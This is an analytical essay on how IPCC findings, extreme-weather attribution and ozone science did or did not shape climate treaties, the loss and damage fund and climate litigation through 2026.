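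The administration's internal arguments in 1997 support the same conclusion. *Kyoto Redux?* (Wampler, 2009) reproduces a set of the papers. The State Department wanted ambitious cuts, and the Treasury thought them too expensive. Lawrence Summers, the deputy head of the Treasury, suggested that it might be best to have no target at all. Janet Yellen, the president's chief economic adviser, considered even a return to 1990 emissions by 2040 "aggressive", while Kathleen McGinty, his environmental adviser, wanted it by 2010. In Wampler's account they disagreed about cost, technology and developing countries, but nobody disputed that people were warming the planet. According to the president's briefing notes, officials could put a price on action more easily than on inaction, and a finding about the cause of warming did not help them estimate the cost of inaction.

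The finding more plausibly gave the administration political cover for a step that some of its officials had wanted since 1993. The administration had not taken that step by the time of the Madrid meeting, but took it eight months later in a speech that relied heavily on the IPCC. But by then fifteen developed countries also expected to miss the voluntary goal, and Wirth and Claussen said openly that the existing approach had failed. Half the negotiating time set in Berlin had also passed, so governments had to settle their positions. The Archive's published selection contains nothing from between February 1993 and July 1996, and a memo from that period might show which of these reasons mattered most.

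Without the finding agreed at Madrid, governments would still have met at Kyoto in December 1997 with instructions to produce some kind of agreement. Germany had already proposed numerical cuts at the Berlin conference, so the European position did not depend on the finding either. But the United States might have held out for voluntary targets, and others might then have settled for them. So the most that can be defended in *Nature*'s claim is that the finding helped make the limits binding, and the evidence for that is mostly the timing of one speech.

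The finding did change what opponents could comfortably argue, at least for a time. In the Senate resolution and the Treasury's memos, they objected to a treaty's cost and unfairness but did not dispute the cause of warming. In March 2001, President Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed Kyoto. He gave the Senate's two reasons, the exemption for developing countries and the harm to the economy, but also described scientific knowledge of the causes of climate change as incomplete.

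## Why did firmer IPCC assessments not bring equally firm treaties?

In January 2001 the IPCC became more confident about what was warming the planet, concluding that greenhouse gases were "likely" (a chance of at least 66 per cent) to have caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Two months later, President Bush described the science as incomplete. The IPCC raised its assessment to "very likely" (over 90 per cent) in 2007 and "extremely likely" (over 95 per cent) in 2013, but governments' commitments to each other did not become correspondingly firmer.

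| IPCC report | Wording on human causes | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection "not likely for a decade or more" | Climate convention, 1992, without binding limits |
| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" | Kyoto, 1997, binding limits for industrialised countries |
| 2001 | "Likely" to explain most recent warming | United States rejected Kyoto; others kept it |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | Copenhagen, 2009, voluntary pledges |
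| 2013 | "Extremely likely" | Paris, 2015, targets that each country sets for itself |
| 2018 | People have caused about 1.0°C of warming | Net-zero pledges, no new treaty |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | First global stocktake, 2023, a call to move away from fossil fuels |

The IPCC's 1990 assessment was its least certain, but it came before the most widely accepted treaty, the UN climate convention. The UN opened negotiations four months after the assessment, and the US Senate quickly approved the convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.S.-Centric Chronology of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The convention contained no measurable, enforceable commitments, so countries gave up little by approving it.

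In 2001 Bush asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work. In June the Academy's committee broadly agreed with the IPCC that recent warming was probably due mostly to human activity. Days later Bush acknowledged the findings, which undercut one of the arguments in his March letter, but still called Kyoto "fatally flawed". Kyoto came into force in 2005 only because Russia joined. Russian emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so Russia could meet its target without effort. The European Union had also recently eased its terms for Russian entry to the World Trade Organization.

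The IPCC's 2007 report raised expectations for the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. A small group of leaders there, including those of the United States and China, drafted an accord that aimed to keep warming below 2°C. Bolivia, Cuba, Sudan and Venezuela blocked its adoption because it was negotiated behind closed doors, and Tuvalu and others thought the accord too weak, so the conference only "took note" of it. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined to take new targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada left it. As the IPCC grew more confident, binding limits came to cover a smaller share of the world's emissions.

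The historian Spencer Weart writes in *International Cooperation* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) that increasingly unequivocal findings drove governments to the Paris Agreement of 2015. The findings probably helped, but the agreement also asked for less than Kyoto had. Each country designs its own plan and should make it more ambitious every five years, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Paris therefore covered nearly every country, which Kyoto never did, but no country had a legal duty to meet its target.

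### Governments had already accepted the cause

Most governments had accepted that people were warming the planet before the later reports appeared. The preamble to the 1992 convention already stated that human activities were increasing greenhouse gases and would cause additional warming, and oil exporters joined on those terms too. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2013 that the main issues in the talks were the same as in 1990. They included how far to cut emissions and by when, how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries, and how to adapt the rules as knowledge improved, but not whether people were causing the warming.

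Even for a government that fully accepted the IPCC's findings, each new report gave less reason to change position than the last. If a government valued limiting emissions in proportion to the chance that greenhouse gases were causing warming, and read each of the IPCC's likelihood terms at its lower limit, the rise from 66 to 90 per cent in 2007 would have increased that value by about 36 per cent. The rise to 95 per cent in 2013 would have added 6 per cent, and complete certainty in 2021 another 5. A government that had already accepted the cause in 1992 would have had no reason to adjust.

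This explains why stronger wording on causes changed so little, but not why governments that accepted the cause still preferred weak treaties. That preference depends on the harm they expected and the cost of avoiding it.

### Who feels the harm, and when

A country pays for its own emissions cuts, but the benefits go to the whole world and arrive mostly over later decades. Better evidence about the causes of climate change does not change this. A state that produces 2 per cent of the world's emissions would hardly affect its own weather even if it phased them out completely.

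The delay between emissions and damage has become a weaker excuse since 1990. By October 2026 the world was about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, and Reuters reported that month, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, that scientists had linked climate change to the summer's wildfires in Europe. Yet commitments have not grown firmer as the damage arrived, as they should have if delay had been the main obstacle. UNEP calculated the same month that existing pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100, slightly more than it had projected a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The more persistent problem is that the benefits of cutting emissions are spread across countries, so a government that suffers a flood this year still cannot prevent the next one by cutting its own emissions.

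### The cost did fall, but late

High costs are a good explanation for the failures of 2001 and 2009, when coal was the cheapest way for most countries to generate more electricity. Governments also went to Copenhagen in 2009 during a deep recession. The explanation is weaker for later years. The IPCC reported in 2022 that between 2010 and 2019 unit costs fell by 85 per cent for solar power and lithium-ion batteries, and by 55 per cent for wind power.

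Cheaper technology helps explain why more countries were willing to make pledges from 2015, but it also made a binding treaty less necessary for them. A state that saves money by building solar farms will build them whether or not its neighbours do. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries at the November 2026 climate conference signed a voluntary pledge to get 35 per cent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. The formal talks on cutting emissions ended without a decision.

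Falling solar prices cut the cost of generating electricity in countries that live by selling oil and gas, such as Saudi Arabia, but they also threaten the price of those countries' exports. So limiting emissions became cheaper for most of the negotiating countries, though probably not for some of those best placed to block a consensus.

### The American Senate and the form of the treaties

The United States can ratify a treaty only with a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and after the Senate's 95–0 resolution of 1997, negotiators knew that a Kyoto-style treaty would not pass. This obstacle shaped the Paris Agreement. In the last hours of the conference, the American delegation found that the text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. That might have created a binding duty requiring the Senate's approval, so the Americans had the word changed to "should". President Obama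 then joined the agreement without a Senate vote.

A US president can leave a climate agreement that a predecessor joined. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports that the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Over those years the IPCC's conclusions only became firmer, while American policy changed each time a different party took the White House.

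However, domestic politics cannot explain the treaties' weakness in general. Canada ratified Kyoto and then withdrew. China and India did not need a senate's approval and still refused binding limits. If the United States had been the only obstacle, the other countries could have agreed on firm limits among themselves after 2001, as ozone negotiators might have done without Britain. Most chose not to, probably because limits that excluded the largest economy would have cost them more and achieved less.

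### The 2018 report and the net-zero pledges

The Paris conference had asked the IPCC to compare 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. Small island states had long pressed for the lower limit, and governments had written it into the agreement as something to "pursue". In October 2018 the IPCC reported that tropical coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. By 2050 the extra half degree could expose up to several hundred million more people to climate-related risks and poverty.

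Carbon dioxide accumulates, much as CFCs did, so temperatures stop rising only when people add no more of it than they remove, a balance called net zero. The scientists also calculated that keeping warming to the lower limit of 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, required emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

The IPCC's 2018 report gave new information even to governments that already accepted the cause of warming. Earlier headline findings supported cutting emissions, but a minister choosing between an 80 per cent cut and a complete one needs to know what the last fifth would achieve. The 2018 report came close to providing this, and it gave a date that she could write into law.

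Britain is the best example. A week after the report was published, ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the legal target of an 80 per cent cut by 2050. The advisers had considered a net-zero target in 2016 and recommended waiting. In May 2019 they recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law the next month. The timing is close enough to credit the report with prompting the review. But the advisers also estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2 per cent of national income a year, the same as Parliament had accepted for the 80 per cent target in 2008, because technology had become cheaper. The report and the fall in costs both contributed to the new target.

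Elsewhere, the link between the IPCC's 2018 report and net-zero targets is weaker. Sweden passed a law in 2017, before the report, requiring net zero by 2045. School strikes and street protests were also putting pressure on European governments in 2019, though many protesters were quoting the IPCC's 2030 figure. The European Union, Japan and South Korea adopted the 2050 date. China chose 2060 and India 2070, which suggests that they took the idea of net zero from the science but based the date on their own plans for growth.

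The weak point of nearly all these pledges is that they fall due after the politicians who made them have left office. In November 2021 the UN climate secretariat calculated that plans for 2030 would leave emissions about 14 per cent above the 2010 level, whereas the 2018 report had called for carbon dioxide to be 45 per cent below it. The report changed what many governments said they wanted in 2050. It is much harder to show that it changed how they ranked the costly choices they faced, except in countries such as Britain that backed the 2050 goal with legal emissions limits for each five-year period.

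At the Katowice climate conference in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, all large oil producers, would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. All four countries belonged to the IPCC, whose members had approved the report's summary line by line two months earlier. Their objection makes sense if they feared that its figure of a 45 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 would become a standard for judging their own plans. The conference finally welcomed the report's "timely completion".

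Later decisions did include IPCC figures. In Dubai in December 2023, governments completed the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. They recognised the IPCC's latest figures, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035 from 2019 levels, and for the first time called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". But the call created no obligation, and no country accepted a share of the 43 per cent cut.

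### The court, the conference and the IPCC in 2026

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the IPCC's reports a legal weight that no conference had given them. The UN General Assembly, urged by Vanuatu, had asked the court what duties states have to protect the climate. The judges treated the reports as the best available science and noted that the participating states, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, agreed on this. They concluded unanimously that countries' Paris targets must reflect their highest possible ambition and that a state that breaches its duties may owe reparations. Some of these duties rest on customary law, so they still bind a state that leaves a treaty.

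The opinion is advisory, and the court cannot enforce it. But if national courts rely on it, a government may come to see high emissions as a legal risk, which would change its incentives without any new finding about the atmosphere.

The United States, by contrast, is leaving the IPCC and the climate convention. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, including these two and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. He gave the same reason for all of them: membership was contrary to American interests. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other members, *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision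 notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the first country to announce that it will leave. No other country had followed by November 2026, the president of the previous year's climate conference told reporters.

That month's conference in Antalya, Turkey, failed to adopt its main political text. The last draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries refused to accept it. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group that blocked any reference to fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for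 a network that campaigns for developing countries, blames the Union, because many of those countries were ready to adopt the text despite its gaps on finance. Both accounts come from interested parties. In either account, governments could acknowledge the expected warming in a draft but could not agree to name its main source.

Governments were also arguing about when the IPCC should deliver its next assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree whether all three parts should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at a conference in late 2028. Europe and the small island states wanted them ready in time, while India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya wanted longer.

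*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules still under discussion. All of them put the first part, on the physical science, in April or May 2028, before the stocktake ends. They differ on the timing of the parts on damage and on ways to cut emissions, which the slowest schedule delays until April and July 2029. Governments were therefore ready to receive the latest evidence on what causes warming, but disagreed over when to receive the reports on how much harm to expect and what to do about it.

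Some of those asking for delay had a reasonable case. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argued that a rushed process would shut out researchers from poorer countries, who do the work unpaid alongside their ordinary jobs. Even the fastest schedules would deliver two of the three parts after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Saudi Arabia and Russia have a more obvious interest in a late report. At Antalya they also objected to the draft decision on cutting emissions, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

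On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but put off talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's physical science working group, called the panel's announcement of the deal "misleading". He accepted that the panel could continue its work, "but under very difficult conditions".

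## How far did extreme-weather attribution help create the loss and damage fund?

The IPCC's findings about the whole planet did not show whether warming had caused a particular country's disaster. Event attribution tries to show this by estimating how far climate change made a single heatwave, flood or storm more likely or more severe. In September 2022 scientists applied it to floods that had killed nearly 1,500 people in Pakistan. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, governments agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", the negotiators' term for climate harm that countries have failed to prevent or adapt to. Rich countries had resisted the idea for three decades. Pakistan was leading the developing countries' negotiating bloc that year, so the scientists' work may have influenced the decision, though the timing alone does not show that it did.

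### How scientists attribute one event

Researchers first define the event. They might choose the wettest five days of the year over a province, with at least as much rain as just fell there. The definition affects the answer, because a five-day downpour and a wet two months can have different causes.

Researchers then estimate two probabilities, which *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) calls *p*₁ and *p*₀. The first is the chance of such an event in today's climate, and the second is its chance in a climate that people had not altered. To estimate *p*₁, they can fit a curve to the highest value in each year of the weather records, because sixty years of records may contain nothing as rare as the event in question. There are no records from a world without human emissions, so to estimate *p*₀ they extend the observed trend back to a cooler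 climate or run climate models without the added greenhouse gases.

If an event has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year now, and would have had a 1-in-400 chance without human emissions, it has become four times as likely. Scientists also report the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, where *p*₀ is the probability without emissions and *p*₁ is the probability now. In this example it is 0.75, so about three of every four such events in today's climate are additional to those expected without emissions. This does not mean that climate change caused three quarters of the damage in any one of them.

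The last step is to state the uncertainty. If the two probabilities come from 4,000 simulated years each, the event occurred in 40 of the years with emissions and 10 of the years without. By chance, another set of simulations could easily produce 6 or 15 instead of 10, and the usual 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 8. If the event never occurs in the simulations without emissions, scientists can give only a lower limit for the ratio. The intervals also assume that the models and records are good enough, as *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) states.

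Heat is easier to attribute than rain. Suppose the hottest day of the year in a district typically varies by about 1°C from its average, following a bell curve, and that average has risen by 1.5°C. Heat that now has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year would have had about a 1 in 15,000 chance without the warming, though the second figure depends heavily on the shape of the far end of the curve, where there are hardly any data. Air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so 1.2°C should make the heaviest rain about 8 per cent heavier. But rainfall varies far more from year to year. If the total for the wettest five days typically varies by 30 per cent, a total that now has a 1 in 100 chance would have had about a 1 in 200 chance before, and this much smaller change is harder to detect. Shifts in the winds can also add to the effect or cancel it, and models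 simulate these shifts less reliably than they simulate warming.

Rahman (2023) points out in *Attribution Science and the Loss and Damage Fund* that low-income countries also have fewer weather stations, and that some of their records exist only on paper or are missing. Researchers there have less data for fitting curves and checking models, which widens the uncertainty range. The same change in weather can therefore produce a weaker finding for a poor country than for a rich one.

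### What scientists could say about Pakistan

Pakistan had more than three times its usual rainfall in August 2022. In the south, Sindh province had seven times its usual amount and Balochistan eight times. The floods affected more than 33 million people and destroyed 1.7 million homes, and preliminary estimates put the damage at about 30 billion dollars. Within weeks, World Weather Attribution, a group that specialises in rapid studies of extreme weather, published *Climate change likely increased extreme monsoon rainfall*.

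The group examined the wettest 60 days over the Indus basin and the wettest five days over the two provinces. Each was roughly a 1-in-100-year event in today's climate. Based on the observed trend alone, the five-day rainfall was about 75 per cent heavier than it would have been without 1.2°C of warming, and the 60-day rainfall about 50 per cent heavier.

Most of the climate models that could reproduce the region's rainfall showed much smaller changes. An increase of 75 per cent is about nine times what the extra water vapour alone would produce. The group could not tell whether warming had altered the monsoon in ways the models missed or natural variation accounted for much of the trend, and said it was not feasible to quantify the overall human role. It was more confident about the five-day rainfall, because most models and observations showed that such bursts had become heavier, by up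 to 50 per cent in some models.

Friederike Otto, who co-founded World Weather Attribution, conceded that a precise figure was hard to give but said "the fingerprints of global warming are evident", according to Imperial College London's *Climate change likely increased heavy rain that led to deadly floods*. The title of the later journal article by Otto, Zachariah and colleagues, *Climate change increased extreme monsoon rainfall, flooding highly vulnerable communities in Pakistan*, omits "likely". The group also named causes unrelated to the atmosphere, including homes built on flood plains, an outdated river management system, and poverty and political instability that had left communities less able to cope.

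### How Pakistan used the floods

At Sharm el-Sheikh the Pakistani prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called the floods a man-made disaster that had struck a country with a very low carbon footprint. His climate minister, Sherry Rehman, made the same case to the press, and the diplomat Nabeel Munir led the negotiations for the G77 and China, a bloc that includes nearly all developing countries. Sharif's claim was much firmer than the study, which had found that climate change probably contributed by an unknown amount and that there were also several local causes.

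In May 2022 World Weather Attribution calculated that climate change had made that spring's heatwave in India and Pakistan about 30 times more likely. Scientists could say less about the role of climate change in Pakistan's floods later that year. But the heatwave had about 90 known deaths, while the floods caused $30 billion in damage. Pakistan's leaders built their case on the floods.

### Why rich countries gave way

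Developing countries wanted a loss and damage fund long before scientists could attribute a flood to climate change. In the early 1990s, the Alliance of Small Island States asked for an international scheme to compensate low-lying countries for damage from rising seas. Scientists published the first attribution study of a single event, the 2003 European heatwave, in 2004. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, a year before the floods, the G77 and China called for a loss and damage "financing facility", and rich countries turned it down. The bloc's aim therefore predated the 2022 floods and the study, so the question is why rich countries gave way in 2022.

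Chatham House's *The historic loss and damage fund* (2023) is the best evidence, because its researchers asked negotiators from both sides what led to the fund. The negotiators credited preparatory work earlier in the year and, above all, the unity of the developing-country bloc. Developing countries had made the fund a "make-or-break" demand from the first day, and campaigners and the media treated it as the test of the whole conference. The article adds that worsening impacts, growing scientific evidence and Pakistan's floods "likely also contributed", without estimating by how much.

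Well into the second week, the European Union, the United States and Britain were still offering only a process that might lead to a decision later. Late on Thursday evening, the day before the conference was due to end, the European Union announced that it could accept a fund if the money went to the most vulnerable countries, a wider range of donors contributed, and the conference made progress on cutting emissions. The announcement surprised many negotiators. The United States would now have had to block the fund without its main ally, and it dropped its opposition by Saturday. The talks ran 40 hours past the deadline, according to Mother Jones.

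Rich countries do not seem to have changed their minds about the fund itself. One of their negotiators told Chatham House that the talks had been "going nowhere" and might have ended with no agreement on emissions either. The negotiator's government moved to break the deadlock but still did not think a new fund was the best solution. The negotiator had little to gain by admitting this, so it deserves some trust. These governments presumably still wanted no fund, but accepted one because the bloc had left them only that or a failed conference.

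Before Sharm el-Sheikh, opponents of a new fund doubted that it would add anything to existing aid organisations, expected it to take years to set up, and feared a legal duty to pay compensation. These objections also suggest that attribution had limited influence, because a study of rainfall could not resolve any of them. Such a study could have rebutted a claim that the floods had nothing to do with greenhouse gases, but that was not among the objections the negotiators reported.

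Without World Weather Attribution's study, governments would therefore probably have reached much the same agreement. The floods themselves are harder to discount as an influence, because they gave the bloc's chair a recent and enormous example of what the fund was for and must have made the demand harder to refuse in public. Chatham House spoke to only some of the negotiators, and diplomats may underrate the effect of images and news reports that reached everyone in the room.

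### A fund without liability

Rich countries had taken care that evidence of harm would not oblige them to pay. Governments stated in the decision accompanying the 2015 Paris Agreement that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The conference president repeated this reservation when delegates put the fund on the agenda at Sharm el-Sheikh, and governments included it in the 2023 Dubai decision that set the fund's rules.

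Under those rules, the board should consider how badly an event hit a country relative to its ability to respond, the likely cost of recovery, and the needs of the poorest countries and small islands. An applicant does not need an attribution study. Contributions are voluntary, so a rich government could accept the fund and decide later how much to give. The largest pledge, 100 million dollars, came from the United Arab Emirates, which the 1992 convention does not list among the countries expected to provide finance. Germany pledged 98.4 million and France and Britain a little over 50 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*.

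These sums are small compared with the need, as the position in the second half of 2026 shows:

| | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 countries | 822 |
| Available to the fund in July 2026 | 474 |
| Set aside for the start-up phase | 342 |
| Requested by 119 countries | about 2,800 |
| Largest grant a country can request for one project | 20 |
| Preliminary damage estimate for Pakistan's 2022 floods | about 30,000 |

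The figure for available money comes from Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*. The fund's board had planned to consider its first four projects, in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti, in July 2026. But countries had submitted 176 requests, almost 100 of them on the last day, and the board postponed every decision until December so that it could compare them. According to the fund's own account (FRLD 2026), the board also raised the start-up budget from 250 to 342 million dollars and kept its commitment to spend at least half of it in small island states and the least developed countries. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that Pakistan, four years after its floods, was also waiting for decisions on its three proposals, one of them for 20 million dollars.

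In August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock sent a flood down the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal, killing more than 1,000 people and leaving over 5,000 missing. Nepal asked the loss and damage fund's board for a special decision. In October the board held its first emergency meeting and set aside 20 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of the lower estimate of the damage. Nepal still had to submit a proposal. Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) reports that the European Union's representative insisted at the meeting that the decision did not set a precedent, and that Pakistan's representative objected. The fund had still paid out nothing when the Antalya conference opened in November, according to Philstar's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

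At Antalya, developing countries tried to make such payments routine. An early draft asked the board to prioritize rapid payments and to consider "indicators and triggers" that would release money after a climate-related extreme event. Hong (2026), writing for a network that campaigns for developing countries, reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the European Union called this "micro-managing" the board. The final text only encourages the board to learn from its emergency meeting.

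### Should attribution decide who gets paid?

A trigger of that kind would have to distinguish climate-related disasters from others, and researchers disagree about whether attribution can do this. Rahman supports using it, arguing that some countries would refuse to contribute if payments depended on political criteria, whereas donors and recipients might accept a scientific test as unbiased. Attribution could also identify who should pay, including countries that have become large emitters since 1992. The European Union wanted those countries included, but including them might split the bloc of developing countries whose unity had won the fund.

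The simplest method multiplies the damage by the fraction of attributable risk. With a fraction of 0.75, a storm that caused 400 million dollars of damage would qualify for 300 million. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* adds up losses worldwide this way, but presents its totals as a demonstration, because reliable attribution studies of most damaging events are still years away. The method could not have produced a figure for Pakistan's floods, because World Weather Attribution could not determine the fraction.

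Critics object that tying payments to attribution would favour countries hit by the disasters scientists understand best. RNZ's *Compensating poorer countries for climate damage* warns that a country hit by a heatwave might receive more, relative to its losses, than one hit by a storm. It adds that attribution cannot yet handle compound events, such as a drought followed by a heatwave. Countries with the fewest weather stations would also struggle most to prove a claim, because their records are poor.

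In *How can event attribution science underpin financial decisions on Loss and Damage?* (2024), Coumou, Arias and colleagues, including Otto, look for a way around these problems. They accept that the uncertainties are deep and that the choice of method raises ethical questions, and they propose combining the usual probability calculations with other lines of evidence. According to Global Plant Council's *Multi method framework for climate event attribution*, they also want scientists to issue quick statements in words, during a disaster or even before one, so that governments can get money without waiting for a number. Rahman similarly proposes working out an average human contribution for each type of event in each region and applying that instead of commissioning a study of each event.

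Both proposals would give up some precision to get money out sooner, and at the fund's present size the lost precision hardly matters. If scientists found that climate change caused only a tenth of the damage in Nepal, that share would still be 256 million dollars by the lower estimate of 2.56 billion, more than twelve times the most Nepal could ask for in one application. A precise percentage would matter only if the fund had enough money to pay claims in full, or if a court had to set damages.

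### Naming the emitters

Litigants can use more exact figures, and in 2025 researchers tried to supply them in two studies in *Nature*. Both studies linked harm to the "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, and counted the companies' own emissions as well as those from customers burning their fuel.

In April, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated what extreme heat had cost the world economy between 1991 and 2020. They simulated global temperatures with all emissions and again without one company's emissions, then calculated how much hotter those emissions had made hot days in each region. They used past data on heat and growth to estimate the income lost as a result. They attributed losses of 28 trillion dollars to 111 companies. The estimate for Chevron ranged from 791 billion to 3.6 trillion dollars because uncertainty builds up at each step.

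In September, Yann Quilcaille and his colleagues examined 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 carbon majors. They found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest producers would have been enough to make possible more than 50 heatwaves that had been virtually impossible before industrialisation. Their result does not depend on an estimate of economic losses, which is the weakest step in Callahan and Mankin's causal chain. Neither study settles whether a company that sold oil is more responsible than the people who burned it or the governments that allowed its sale and use.

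Courts have begun to consider whether emitters are liable for climate damage. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian Andes, sued the German power company RWE in 2015 because a melting glacier had enlarged a lake above his town. He asked RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, the company's estimated share of industrial emissions since the industrial revolution. In May 2025 a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such harm, even abroad, but rejected his claim because its experts put the risk of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1 per cent.

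Multnomah County in Oregon sued ExxonMobil, Chevron and others in 2023 over a heatwave that killed 69 people there in June 2021. Nobody doubts the harm, and World Weather Attribution had found that the heat would have been at least 150 times rarer without climate change, but the county still has to persuade a court that fuel producers are legally responsible. By the end of 2025 no court had ordered a fuel company to pay for the damage from a particular weather event.

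The clause that excludes liability from the fund does not prevent such lawsuits against companies or settle what states owe each other. In its 2025 opinion on climate duties, the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming reparations would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful act and the damage it suffered. The court added that this would be difficult for climate change but not impossible.

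In October 2025 a group of farmers from Sindh notified RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials that they would sue over their losses in the 2022 floods. Scientists cannot yet say how much of the rain was due to climate change.

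## Does it matter who is shown to bear the harm?

Climate harm falls unevenly, which is one reason developing countries wanted a loss and damage fund. The earlier example of two polluting states left out this unevenness because each state's restraint benefited both states equally.

Suppose each of two states, A and B, loses 4 by restraining itself, and each state's restraint brings a benefit of 3 to both. Neither acts alone, but both would accept a joint deal that leaves each with a net gain of 2. Now suppose scientists find that most of the harm falls on A. Each state's restraint still brings a total benefit of 6, but A receives 5 of it and B only 1.

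| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | −2 |
| Only A restrains | 1 | 1 |
| Only B restrains | 5 | −3 |
| Neither restrains | 0 | 0 |

A now does better by restraining itself, whatever B does. B would lose 2 under the joint deal but gain 1 without restraining itself if A acts alone, so B refuses the deal. The finding lowers their combined total from 4 to 2 if they had been about to sign, and raises it from 0 to 2 if they had been deadlocked.

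A can restore the deal by paying B. B's restraint is worth 5 to A and costs B a net 3, so any payment between 3 and 5 leaves both better off than if A acts alone. With a payment of 4, each ends up with 2, as before the finding. But B now gains by seeming not to care. If its true benefit were 2, it would accept any payment above 2, but it would have no reason to admit this.

### Who expected skin cancer?

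In its 1989 synthesis for governments, UNEP estimated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would make non-melanoma skin cancer 3 per cent more common, mainly among people with little pigment in their skin. It expected that under the original Montreal Protocol, ozone would fall by a further 7 to 11 per cent at high latitudes by 2050, but by only 1 to 3.5 per cent in the tropics. These cancers would therefore become about 21 to 33 per cent more common at high latitudes and 3 to 10.5 per cent more common in the tropics, where most people have more protective pigment.

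North America, Europe and Japan used about 80 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty controlled. They also expected most of the resulting skin cancer, and could prevent much of it by cutting their own use. This helps explain why the EPA, whose estimate depended on skin cancer deaths, found the cuts worth making for the United States even without a treaty.

Other governments saw less reason to pay. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The remark was fair about skin cancer and about who had caused the damage, but poor countries had more at stake than it implied. UNEP calculated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would blind another 100,000 people worldwide through cataracts, and it considered eye damage and infectious disease especially serious in the tropics. Ultraviolet light could also reduce harvests and fish stocks in countries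 already short of food. In experiments that simulated a 25 per cent ozone loss, some important crop varieties yielded up to a quarter less.

Scientists could quantify the skin cancer and cataracts caused by ozone loss, but few of its other harms. An official adding up a treaty's benefits would therefore have counted the main danger to light-skinned people and left out much of the danger to farmers and fishing communities in poor countries. The harm appeared unequal partly because of what researchers had been able to measure.

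### Paying others to join

Developing countries used less than a tenth as much of these chemicals per head as rich ones, but their use was likely to grow, and China, India and Brazil already made CFCs. By the EPA's figures, the United States would gain about $2.2 trillion more if the other parties joined than if it acted alone. This corresponds to the 5 that A gains from B's restraint in the example, which is the most A should be willing to pay. The American figure includes the gain from Europe and Japan joining, and they needed no payment, but even a small part of it would have justified a generous offer to poorer countries.

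In 1989, UNEP's experts suggested raising the money through a charge on CFC use or a small percentage of each rich country's national income, paid either directly to recipients or through a fund. Recipients could repay part of the money from savings, because some replacement technologies cost less to run, but part would have to be grants. Governments created the Multilateral Fund the following year.

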